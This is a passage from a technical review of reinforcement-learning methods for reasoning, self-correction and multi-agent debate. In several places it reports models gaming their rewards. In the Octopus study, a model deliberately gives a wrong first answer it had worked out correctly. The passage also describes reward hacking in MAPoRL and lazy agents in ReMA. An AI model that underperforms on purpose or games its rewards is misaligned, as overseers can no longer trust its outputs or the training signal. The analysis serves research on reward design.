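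Y = β × (model) + γ × log(length) + (effect of the problem) + error

Y is 1 if a trace shows the behaviour more than once and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β is the difference in Y between two models on the same problem, adjusted for length. A β of 0.345 means the behaviour is 34.5 percentage points more likely to appear more than once.

| Behaviour | Agreement with human | DeepSeek-R1 vs DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B vs Qwen-2.5-32B |
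|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | 0.63 | +0.345 | +0.459 |
| Perspective shifts | 0.74 | +0.213 | +0.378 |
| Conflicts of perspectives | 0.86 | +0.012 | +0.293 |
| Reconciliation | 0.66 | +0.191 | +0.344 |

Conflict, the behaviour most like debate, shows no clear difference between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.127). Poor measurement probably doesn't explain this, because agreement between Gemini and the human was highest for conflict. QwQ does show a large increase in conflict.

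Reinforcement learning may not be responsible for the other DeepSeek differences. DeepSeek-R1 was first fine-tuned on thousands of examples that *DeepSeek-R1* describes as having a "conversational, human-aligned thinking process", and some of its conversational style could come directly from them. R1-Zero skipped this fine-tuning, so it would have made a cleaner comparison.

Kim and colleagues also used Gemini to count the voices in each trace and describe each voice's personality and expertise. In one of DeepSeek-R1's chemistry solutions, Gemini identified five voices, including a "critical verifier" that disputed earlier assumptions. DeepSeek-V3's solution to the same problem had one voice and a wrong answer. To test the method, they removed the speaker labels from transcripts of human debates, and Gemini assigned about 73 percent of the tokens to the right speaker. But those transcripts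 did have several speakers, which may not be true of the traces. The instructions to Gemini also listed "wait", "but" and "however" as signs of a new perspective, so Gemini will tend to count more voices in a trace with many of these words, even if it contains only one perspective.

These behaviours may partly explain the reasoning models' better answers. A statistical analysis of the traces attributes 0.07 of the total effect of 0.26 on accuracy to conversational and emotional behaviour, and another 0.01 to the checking and backtracking that this behaviour encourages. However, the analysis can't rule out that training improved the models' reasoning and made them more conversational independently.

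### Turning up surprise

The second kind of evidence comes from changing a model's internal activity while it writes. Kim and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks this activity down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable patterns in text. They chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and appears mostly in conversation. At every token they changed the activity in one layer of the model:

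h′ = h + s·d

Here h is the original activity, d is the direction associated with the feature and s is the strength of the change. The test used 1,024 Countdown problems and DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent with s = +10 and fell to 23.8 percent with s = −10.

This is causal evidence that the feature affects accuracy. Random conversation-related features also helped more than other random features, but only by about four points. It is less clear whether the conversation produced the improvement. In one example, the task was to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, the model wrote a short solution that used 2.5 and 1.5, which were not among the given numbers. With positive steering, it wrote a much longer response, trying one combination after another until it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75. The extra length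 may itself have helped, since a model that tries more combinations has more chances to succeed. Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they measured the change in behaviour, but they don't report doing so for accuracy.

Internal conflict also poorly explains the results of negative steering, which removed an average of 1.35 conflicts per trace but lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points. Positive steering added 1.06 conflicts and raised accuracy by 27.7 points. Verification changed more in line with accuracy, falling by 2.3 instances per trace under negative steering and rising by 5.8 under positive steering. Surprise may have helped mainly by getting the model to test more candidate solutions.

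### Training with and without dialogue

The third kind of evidence bears most directly on reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown for 250 steps with this reward:

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

A well-formatted response received a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0.1 if it was wrong, regardless of how conversational it was. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent during training. Among the conversational behaviors, question-answering increased first, followed by conflicts and perspective shifts. Perspective shifts declined after about step 160, and reconciliation hardly increased.

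One response from step 120 shows that more conversation does not always mean better reasoning. The model had to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. Gemini identified two voices in the response, one trying calculations and the other commenting on the failures with remarks such as "It seems like we need to rethink our approach." But the eight attempts contain only four different calculations, because the model kept rearranging the same terms. It ended by suggesting that the problem might be impossible, although 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14.

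Kim and colleagues tested whether conversation helps learning by training copies of the base models on different examples before giving them the same reinforcement learning. Some copies learned from dialogues in which two to four characters solved Countdown problems together, while others learned from solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. Both sets of examples had correct answers.

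| Model | Training step | Accuracy after dialogue priming | Accuracy after monologue priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

The unprimed models learned more slowly than either primed version, though the unprimed Qwen eventually caught up with the dialogue-primed one. Dialogue priming seems to have sped up early learning more than monologue priming did, but it is uncertain whether that advantage lasts. The main text reports that the dialogue-primed models reached a higher final accuracy, while the caption to the training curves describes the two primed versions as eventually converging.

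The comparison with monologue is useful because both groups received extra fine-tuning on the same problems, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having several voices. The prompt that generated the dialogues encouraged disagreement, and characters who disagree are likely to check each other's calculations and abandon bad approaches. Gandhi and colleagues had already raised Llama to Qwen's level with examples of checking and backtracking that didn't require multiple characters. Comparing the dialogues with monologues that contain equally frequent checks would show whether the additional voices contribute anything.

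Kim and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to another subject. They primed models with Countdown dialogues, then trained them to judge 23,299 political claims from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact as true, half true or false. The primed models improved faster at first than unprimed models. But this test had no monologue group, so fine-tuning on any worked solutions might have had the same effect. The paper also doesn't give accuracy figures for this comparison.

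### Does visible reflection change the answer?

Once a model has written an answer, further reflection rarely changes it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to mark every point where a response reached a possible final answer, and compared each answer with the next. In over 90 percent of cases, both answers were correct or the second repeated the same wrong answer. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2 percent.

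That 2 percent understates the effect of reflection, because a model can't correct an answer that is already right, and a model that restates its answer five times adds five confirmations to the count. The change in accuracy is a better measure. Everything after the first answer used 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. If a model's first answers are right 70 percent of the time, a gain of three points removes a tenth of its errors.

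The measure also misses any correction made before the first answer. If a model restarts the algebra halfway through to fix a mistake, Kang and colleagues count all of this as work towards the first answer. The omission probably matters most on harder problems, where they found that models reached their first answer later and gave fewer answers afterwards. Kim and colleagues counted behaviour throughout the trace and found the opposite pattern in DeepSeek-R1, with about six conflicts per trace on graduate-level science questions and 0.5 on simple logical expressions. Both results make sense if, on hard problems, models do most of their reconsidering before they give an answer.

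Comparing responses with and without reflection gives little sign of a consistent benefit either. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses from R1-Zero to each of a set of MATH problems that sometimes prompted reflection. On nearly half of the problems, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. Reflection could still help, because a model may reflect mostly when an attempt is already going badly, which would lower the accuracy of responses with reflection.

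d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in the middle of a response. They analysed more than a million traces, from hundreds of training checkpoints and three kinds of reasoning task. Such changes were rare, did not become more frequent with training and seldom improved accuracy. This conflicts with DeepSeek's account of an aha moment but not necessarily with its word count, because a model can write "wait" and then carry on with the same approach.

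The timing of a reconsideration seems to matter. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro triggered a change of strategy at high entropy (when the model was very uncertain), accuracy reliably improved. A model may therefore be able to benefit from reconsidering but not do it at the right moments. An outcome reward provides only weak guidance on timing, since useful and unnecessary checks in a correct response earn the same credit.

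Reflective text may be more useful for training a model than for correcting a particular answer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off at different points, from after the first answer to after the sixth, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Models trained on the longest solutions scored about four points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. This was supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning might work differently.

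Rewarding only correct answers can therefore make self-questioning more frequent, at least in models that already do some of it. The evidence that self-questioning speeds learning is stronger than the evidence that it causes correct answers, because both priming studies changed the starting behaviour and then applied the same training. However, those studies used 3-billion-parameter models and mainly one arithmetic game. In the evidence on correct answers, steering raised accuracy but also led to longer searches. Reflection after a first answer corrects few mistakes, which is a reason to reward successful correction directly.

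## Which rewards teach a model to correct its own answers?

In 2023, asking a language model to review its own reasoning usually made its answers worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again with the review in the prompt. On GSM8K, GPT-4 fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after one review and to 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5 lost about a point there, but on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one review cut its accuracy from 75.8 to 38.1 percent. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their reasoning was correct, and that asking for a review pushed them towards a different option.

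Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3 percent on GSM8K and 89.7 percent on CommonSenseQA. A model that revises only its wrong answers can't lose accuracy, and on multiple-choice questions it can gain accuracy just by guessing among the remaining options. Correcting answers with such outside feedback is easier than unaided self-correction.

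Some newer models spoil far fewer right answers when they reconsider, but they don't fix many wrong ones either. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) added "Wait" to the answers of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model that accepts images as well as text. Accuracy went from 79.8 to 79.9 percent, with 0.3 percent of the answers changing from wrong to right and 0.2 percent from right to wrong. The larger change since 2023 is that models trained with reinforcement learning to correct themselves have improved their answers without outside feedback at test time. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that much of the later work builds on.

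### Three ways to earn the same reward

The obvious approach is to have the model answer twice and reward it if the second answer is right. On the concert question, where the correct answer is 40, this gives the same reward to three very different behaviours.

| What the model does | First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem at once and repeats itself | 40 | 40 | 1 |
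| Corrects a real mistake | 38.4 | 40 | 1 |
| Works out 40 but holds it back | 38.4 | 40 | 1 |
| Repeats a mistake | 38.4 | 38.4 | 0 |

When Kumar and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini models, both answers became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon repeated its first answer in most cases. The model uses the same weights for both answers, so training that improves the second also improves the first. On the training problems, getting the answer right the first time and repeating it earns as much reward as correcting a wrong answer. On new problems, the first answer is wrong more often, and a model that has only learned to repeat itself can't correct it.

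This reward neither encourages nor discourages holding back, which takes more work than repeating a right answer.

Fine-tuning on examples of corrections does little to teach a model to correct its own answers. Kumar and colleagues paired wrong solutions from Gemini 1.5 Flash with right ones and trained the model on the pairs. The trained model scored 52.4 percent on MATH500 on its first attempt and 54.2 percent on its second. When they added pairs in which both solutions were right, to discourage needless changes, it scored 55.0 percent on both attempts, and no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The model also got better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting its own new ones. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on mistakes it has just made.

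### How SCoRe separates the two attempts

Kumar and colleagues call their method SCoRe, for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning. After its first attempt, right or wrong, the model receives the same instruction to rewrite its solution because there might be an error. A program checks both answers during training, and at test time the model isn't told whether its answers are correct.

**Stage I** trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. The quantity to maximise is

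r₂ − β × KL(first attempt)

Here r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for the first attempt have moved from the original model's. Since the first attempt still fails about as often as before, the model can raise its reward only by learning to correct that attempt in the second. In the mathematics run, the weight on this KL term, β, was 0.1, ten times the weight of the ordinary constraint that keeps the whole model close to the original.

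**Stage II** trains both attempts. The first earns r₁, which is 1 or 0 for its own correctness. The second earns

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

with α = 10. The added term is a bonus proportional to the change in correctness.

| First → second answer | Reward for first attempt | Bonus | Total reward for second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | +10 | 11 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
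| Right → wrong | 1 | −10 | −10 |

Suppose the model produces one pair of each kind and the baseline is the average reward for the second attempt, which is 0.5. The advantages, in the order of the table, are −0.5, +10.5, +0.5 and −10.5. Without the bonus they would be −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. The bonus doesn't change the advantages for the two repeated answers, but it makes those for the two changes in correctness 21 times as large.

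The bonus could also teach the model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. If the model were trained on the total reward for both attempts, that would be the best policy, because going from wrong to right would earn 11 and being right twice would earn only 2. SCoRe avoids this by training each attempt only on its own reward, so the tokens of the first attempt get r₁ and no share of the bonus. First-attempt accuracy on MATH500 was 60.0 percent with or without the bonus, so there is no sign that the model learned to give wrong first answers deliberately.

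Kumar and colleagues also tried crediting the first attempt with 80 percent of the second attempt's reward, using α = 1, but the model went back to repeating its first answer. At these settings, the first attempt earns 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 if both answers are right and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 if only the second is, so the model would not have gained by holding back a right answer on the first attempt. With α = 10, going from wrong to right would have earned the first attempt 8.8.

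The results on MATH500 for Gemini 1.5 Flash show what each part contributes.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |

Revising its answers lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised it by 4.4 points after SCoRe training. The headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between these two changes, not a rise in accuracy. Most of it, 14.4 points, came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The untrained model did this on 15.8 percent of the problems, perhaps because the prompt suggested an error, and SCoRe cut this to 1.4 percent. Corrections rose only from 4.6 to 5.8 percent of all problems, although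 SCoRe also left fewer wrong answers to correct. The share of wrong first answers that the model corrected rose from about a tenth to 14.5 percent.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is a tougher comparison, reaching 61.8 percent with one answer. SCoRe's second answer was 2.6 points better, or 13 problems out of 500, but required generating two solutions per problem. SCoRe also did well at matched compute, however. A majority vote over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 solutions, each revised once by the model, raised it by 10.5 points.

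The gain between attempts was larger in programming. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of Python problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. After SCoRe training, the model solved 52.4 percent of the problems on its first attempt and 64.6 percent on its second. Without that training, it went from 53.7 to 56.7 percent. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 12.2-point gain with SCoRe equals 20 problems. In mathematics, revisions beyond the second attempt helped slightly and then stopped helping.

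### When the bonus reaches the first answer

SCoRe can reward the attempts separately because they are separate responses. A reasoning model usually checks its work within one response, which normally gets one reward. To study this case, Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to write a complete solution, a correction marker, and a second complete solution in one response.

They first gave a reward of 1 if the second answer was right and 0 otherwise. Accuracy before and after the marker stayed nearly identical throughout training, as in the experiment with Gemini. Then they tried a shaped reward from earlier work:

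| First → second answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1.00 |
| Right → right | 0.75 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0.00 |
| Right → wrong | −0.25 |

All four values fit the formula r₂ − 0.25r₁, so a right first answer lowers the reward by a quarter of a point, whatever comes after it. After about 200 training steps, the model began giving wrong first answers to avoid this penalty. One problem gave the ratio of AB to AC as 2:5 and the length of AC as 25, and asked for AB. The model worked out 10, wrote that the correct option was B, and then gave D as its first answer. After the marker, it solved the problem again, answered B and received the full reward. Training became unstable, and the model's reasoning eventually got worse.

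The reward for SCoRe's second attempt, 11r₂ − 10r₁, has the same form but penalises a right first answer far more heavily. In SCoRe, however, that penalty affects only the text written after the first answer is fixed. In a single response with a single reward, it also affects the tokens of the first answer.

Ding and colleagues' remedy, Octopus, restores the separation and supplies more corrections to learn from. Without it, fewer than 1 percent of training responses went from wrong to right, even when the prompt encouraged corrections.

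1. The model writes eight responses to a question. The trainer cuts each one at the marker and joins every first half to every second half, which gives 64 combinations. If three responses are right both times and five are wrong both times, none contains a correction, but 5 × 3 = 15 of the combinations do. Training uses the original eight and eight of the combinations, chosen to balance right and wrong endings.
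2. In the first stage, updates from the reward change only the probabilities of tokens after the marker, and a KL constraint keeps the first half close to the original model's. Ding and colleagues keep the shaped reward here, because it can no longer encourage a wrong first answer.
3. The second stage also trains the first half, but only in responses where both answers are right or both are wrong. If the response goes from wrong to right, its positive reward would otherwise reinforce the wrong first answer.

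The resulting model averaged 71.7 percent on seven tests with images, compared with 62.2 before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning with 16 fresh responses per question reached 70.7, but each of its training steps took 38 percent longer. Without the recombined responses, the average fell to 67.4. Random recombination, which didn't favour corrections, gave 68.6, so the corrections mattered more than the additional data.

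The one-point lead over ordinary training may partly reflect help from a larger model, which the ordinary runs did not have. Before reinforcement learning, Ding and colleagues taught the response format with 10,000 examples in which the larger model, having seen the reference answer, wrote the second solution. When the small model wrote both solutions, later reinforcement learning improved it less.

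It is also unclear how much the model learns about finding errors. The model wrote the recombined second half after a different attempt, so that half can't refer to the particular mistake in the first. The method may mostly teach the model to solve the problem again from the beginning.

### Rewarding the reflection

Another way to keep a model from holding back on its first attempt is to reward only its reflection. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) starts with problems the model has already failed. The model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and tries again. If the retry succeeds, GRPO rewards the tokens of the reflection and sets the advantage of all other tokens to zero. The model can't gain from failing on purpose, because the reward never directly affects the first attempt.

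They tested this on Countdown, the arithmetic game used in the experiments on spontaneous reflection, and on function calling, where the model must choose the right software function and fill in its parameters.

| Task and model | Untrained, first try | Untrained, after retry | Trained, first try | Trained, after retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 6.0% | 10.2% | 34.9% | 45.0% |
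| Countdown, Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% | 50.3% |
| Function calling, Qwen-2-7B | 66.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
| Function calling, Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9% | 70.9% | 68.7% | 74.9% |

The retry scores depend on outside feedback even after training. A verifier identifies which first tries failed, and the model retries only those, so retrying can't lower the score. The share of failures that the model repairs is more informative. It rose from 9 to 15 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B on Countdown and from 17 to 20 percent for Llama on function calling.

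More surprisingly, first tries also improved a great deal, although training rewarded no tokens in them. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practice in reflection improves reasoning in general, but their other tests don't support this. After training on Countdown, Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 84.2 to 82.1 percent on GSM8K and from 42.3 to 40.3 percent on MATH. A likelier explanation is that useful reflections on Countdown contain advice about how to play it, and learning to write this advice changes the same weights that produce the next first try.

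*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) extends the idea from one problem to a batch. One model reads an agent's recent attempts and rewrites the agent's standing instructions. The agent then replays the same k tasks under the new instructions, and the reward for the rewrite is

(score on task 1 + … + score on task k) / k

If the agent solves six of ten replayed tasks, the rewrite earns 0.6. This reward could also favour instructions that contain the answers to those ten tasks. The prompt specifies that the instructions should help on future tasks, but the reward doesn't measure whether they do.

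### Turning corrections into better first attempts

Two methods from 2026 use outside feedback to produce corrections during training, then teach the model to act correctly without that feedback. Both rely on messages from the environment as well as a score.

*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is designed to assign credit only from the point where an attempt went wrong. Suppose an agent has to put a clean mug on a desk. It finds a mug by turn 3 but walks past the sink at turn 4, and fails. GRPO would lower the probability of everything the agent did, including finding the mug. In R3L, the model reads the environment's messages, writes a diagnosis that identifies turn 4 as the mistake, and restarts from that turn with its own advice in the prompt. The trainer then removes the advice so that the model learns to use the sink without it. Updates skip the first three turns, which both attempts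 share. R3L also triples the advantages of successful attempts, because failures would otherwise dominate the updates on hard tasks.

In tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Shi and colleagues removed one component at a time and found that the turning point mattered least to success on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and GSM8K.

| Training | ALFWorld | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| R3L | 92.8% | 72.1% |
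| Without credit from the turning point | 91.4% | 70.6% |
| Without extra weight on successes | 88.1% | 68.5% |
| Without reflection and retry | 89.4% | 56.2% |
| GRPO | 72.0% | 47.4% |

On ALFWorld, R3L beat GRPO by 20.8 points, and by 17.4 points without any reflection. Reflection mattered much more on GSM8K, where removing it lowered the score by 15.9 points. R3L had less room to improve on GRPO with larger models. With Qwen2.5-7B, R3L scored 94.8 percent on ALFWorld and GRPO scored 93.3, although R3L kept a clear lead on MATH500, at 65.8 percent against 57.2.

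In the same experiments, Shi and colleagues compared rewarding reflections with ordinary GRPO, a comparison missing from Bensal and colleagues' main results. In this reproduction, rewarding reflections beat GRPO on all six mathematics tests with the 1.5-billion-parameter model but lost on five of the six with the 7-billion-parameter model. A small model that seldom succeeds may have more to gain from a second attempt.

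*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the whole sequence of attempt, reflection and retry. If the first attempt scores too low, the model reads the feedback, reflects and tries again. The reflection earns the same reward as the retry. A consolidation step then uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to produce the successful retry from the original task alone. During training, the model also stores reflections that worked and can reuse them on later tasks.

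To match the training compute, ordinary reinforcement learning got ten attempts per task, and the new method got five first attempts and five retries. The tests were two grid games, Sokoban and FrozenLake, and HotpotQA, where the model searches for documents and combines facts from them. These are the final scores of Qwen3-4B, out of 1:

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Experiential reinforcement learning | Same method with a plain retry |
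|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

In the plain retry, the model saw its first attempt and a general request to improve, but wrote no reflection. This produced most of the gain on Sokoban but did much worse than ordinary training on FrozenLake, so a retry without a diagnosis can be a poor use of half the attempts. The gain on Sokoban was also large partly because the model wasn't told the rules, which is unusual. A failed first attempt therefore revealed facts about the game that the model couldn't have worked out by reasoning alone. Olmo-3-7B improved much less on Sokoban, from 0.04 to 0.20, and did slightly better without the memory, possibly because it kept reusing bad advice.

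### Rewarding each improvement to a program

Programs suit finer rewards because tests can score every version. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ReflexiCoder*, train Qwen3-8B to write a program and then revise it in one or more cycles of reflection, all within one response. The trainer runs the tests, but the model never sees the results, either in training or in use. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. Any other response with n cycles earns

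R = 1 + P(n) × (0.5T + E)

T gives 1 point if the final program passes every test and adds a smaller amount for the changes along the way. Improving a program or preserving a perfect one counts in its favour, while making it worse or leaving its faults in place counts against it. P(n) is 1 for up to five cycles and shrinks after that. E rewards efficiency:

E = (1 if the final program is good enough, otherwise 0)/n + (final score − first score)/(n − 1, or 1 if that is larger)

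Suppose the first program scores 0.4 and the final one scores 1. If the improvement takes one cycle, E = 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. If it takes two, E = 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The trained model reflected exactly once on all 164 HumanEval problems and on 1,139 of the 1,140 in BigCodeBench, a broader programming test.

But a program that is perfect from the start and stays perfect through one cycle has E = 1, which is 0.6 less than one that starts at 0.4. This creates the same incentive to hold back that spoiled training in the vision-language model. We can't tell from the benchmark scores whether the incentive had any effect here, because they don't include the first programs in responses that contain a reflection.

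On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, removing P(n) lowered accuracy only from 52.2 to 52.1 percent. Removing E lowered it to 42.4 percent, and removing the rewards for step-by-step improvement lowered it to 39.2 percent. Across three of the harder programming tests, training with the full reward scored an average of 5.2 points higher than reinforcement learning with a simple pass-or-fail reward.

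Most of the benefit appeared even without reflection. Qwen3-8B scored 37.8 percent on LiveCodeBench before training. The trained model scored 52.2 percent when it answered once, with no instruction to reflect, and 54.1 percent with a reflection. On problems from the competition site CodeForces, the three scores were 23.7, 37.3 and 37.7 percent. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern with supervised fine-tuning, where training on longer reflections mainly improved first answers. On HumanEval, responses with a reflection averaged about 2,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 without one, because the model reasoned more briefly before writing its first program when it was going to reflect.

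## How can agents be rewarded for persuading and correcting one another?

Promising agents a payoff in the prompt does not make them debate better. Wynn and colleagues told agents they would earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and asked each to maximise its total. The agents did not abandon correct answers significantly less often, and in many cases they did so more often. But the payoff was only text, and no weights changed. *MAPoRL2* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses rewards to train the models instead. In its method, MAPoRL, several models discuss a question over a few turns, a verifier scores their responses, and reinforcement learning updates all the models together. The reward also depends on how a response affects the other agents' answers.

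### Why train the partners together?

Park and colleagues justify joint training with a game in which each agent can either collaborate or act alone. In a debate, collaborating might mean checking a peer's algebra, while acting alone means resubmitting one's own answer. Collaborating takes effort, and it is worthwhile only if the partner collaborates too.

A two-turn version shows where the threshold lies. Acting alone earns 0.5 per turn. Collaborating on the first turn earns only 0.3, but if both agents do it, each earns 1 on the second turn. Otherwise the second turn earns 0.5. If the partner collaborates with probability p, the totals are

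collaborate first: 0.3 + 1 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.5p

act alone: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

Collaborating is worthwhile only if p, the probability that the partner collaborates, is at least 0.4. Suppose we train one agent with a frozen partner that collaborates 20 percent of the time. Collaborating then yields an average reward of 0.9, so reinforcement learning will teach the agent to ignore its partner, which is the best policy in this case.

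Joint training allows p, the probability that an agent collaborates, to rise, but doesn't guarantee it. If both agents start by collaborating 30 percent of the time, collaborating earns 0.95, and each has a reason to do it less. An extra 0.1 for collaborating on the first turn lowers the threshold to 20 percent. Both agents are then above it, so each has a reason to collaborate more.

### Crediting a response for what follows it

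MAPoRL's influence-aware reward combines a response's own score with the scores of the responses that come after it:

R = (v + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …) / (1 + γ + γ² + …)

Here v is the verifier's score for the response, V₁ is the average score of all the agents' responses one turn later, V₂ is the average two turns later, and γ discounts later turns. Suppose there are two turns, two agents and no discount, so γ = 1. An agent's first response scores 0.4, and the next turn's responses score 0.9 and 0.7. The first response then earns

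(0.4 + (0.9 + 0.7)/2) / 2 = (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6

A poor answer that comes before good ones therefore receives a higher reward than its own quality justifies. That is reasonable if the poor answer contained an equation that the later answers needed, but the formula doesn't measure whether it did. The poor answer still receives 0.6 even if the other two agents would have scored 0.9 and 0.7 without reading it.

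Measuring a message's influence properly requires estimating what would have happened without it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a method called C3, which replaces or removes one message and estimates the reward the rest of the discussion would then have earned. If the next turn would have averaged 0.75 with that change instead of 0.8, the message gets credit for 0.05. These estimates take more computation as the number of messages and the length of the discussion grow, which probably explains why most methods use cruder measures.

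It is also unclear how much MAPoRL's results depend on the influence-aware formula, because the training runs used a different, cumulative reward, according to the paper's experimental details.

### Four incentives in the concert run

MAPoRL can add four incentives to the verifier's score, two based on how an agent revises its own answer and two based on how its answer affects the other agents. The concert discussion shows when each would apply. In it, A switched from the correct answer of 40 to 38.4, B switched from 38.4 to 40, and C kept 38.4.

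| Incentive | Who would earn it |
|---|---|
| Leaving a wrong majority | B, for moving to 40 when two of the three agents had said 38.4 |
| Joining a right majority | Nobody yet. If A returned to 40, C could earn it by following A and B |
| Helping others with a wrong but useful answer | Nobody. C could have earned it by writing 1.2x = 48, slipping to x = 42, and giving B the equation |
| Persuading others with a right answer | A, for its first response, because B used A's equation |

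In the numerical example, the agent has a reason to be right, even though the incentive for useful wrong answers might seem to teach it to be wrong on purpose, as happened with some rewards for self-correction. If its first response had scored 0.9 instead of 0.4, with the same responses afterwards, its reward would have been 0.85 instead of 0.6. A bonus for useful mistakes would have to exceed 0.25 for the mistake to bring a higher reward.

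Rewarding an agent for joining a correct majority is riskier, because the agent can see which answer has the majority but not whether that answer is correct. If majorities are usually correct in training, an agent can earn this reward by always following the majority.

### What the MAPoRL experiments found

Park and colleagues trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and on ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether a passage supports, contradicts or leaves open a statement. Agents trained on ANLI also did better on GSM8K, reaching 72.0 percent at the third turn, compared with 64.0 percent for untrained agents. Judging statements can't have taught them much arithmetic, so they may have learned something general about using other agents' responses.

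A test in which the models answered alone supports this. Accuracy was 60.9 percent before training and 60.4 and 61.1 percent after it, so training hardly changed how well they solved problems by themselves. Supervised fine-tuning did not work as a substitute because it lowered accuracy.

The prompts show agents the verifier's scores for earlier responses, so the agents may have learned only to copy the highest-scoring one. That would also explain why they showed no gain when working alone, a gain after discussion, and transfer from one subject to another. Hiding the scores would test this explanation. Park and colleagues also saw reward hacking during training, so a high score from the verifier didn't always mean a good response. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which proposes another way to divide credit among agents, warns that scores from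 the agents themselves or their peers can also be noisy or exploitable.

The results for the four incentives need correcting before anyone quotes them. Two tables list the share of answers that made each transition, followed by two columns of differences. Recomputing the differences from the shares suggests that the two columns are swapped. In addition, the entry printed as 0.0661 should be 0.0681, and the one printed as 0.0686 should be 0.0069. The swap affects the paper's claim about rewarding persuasion, so the printed percentages are not good evidence that this incentive works. The overall gain from joint training doesn't depend on these columns.

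### When one agent stops contributing

A shared reward for the final answer can also teach an agent to contribute little. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) examines ReMA, an earlier system in which one agent plans and monitors the work and the other does the calculations. During training, the second agent increasingly returned blanks or summaries of its partner's messages. On MATH500, the pair scored 75.0 percent before training and 74.4 percent after. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised the trained pair's score to only 75.6 percent.

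Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each conversation's contribution by its number of turns. If two successful conversations each have an advantage of 1, every turn gets 1/2 in a two-turn conversation and 1/4 in a four-turn one. This favours lazy replies, which tend to end the conversation sooner. When conversations fail, the division penalises each turn less in longer ones, as GRPO's division by response length does in longer responses. The bias towards laziness therefore comes from successful conversations, although Zhang and colleagues argue that the division favours short conversations in failures too.

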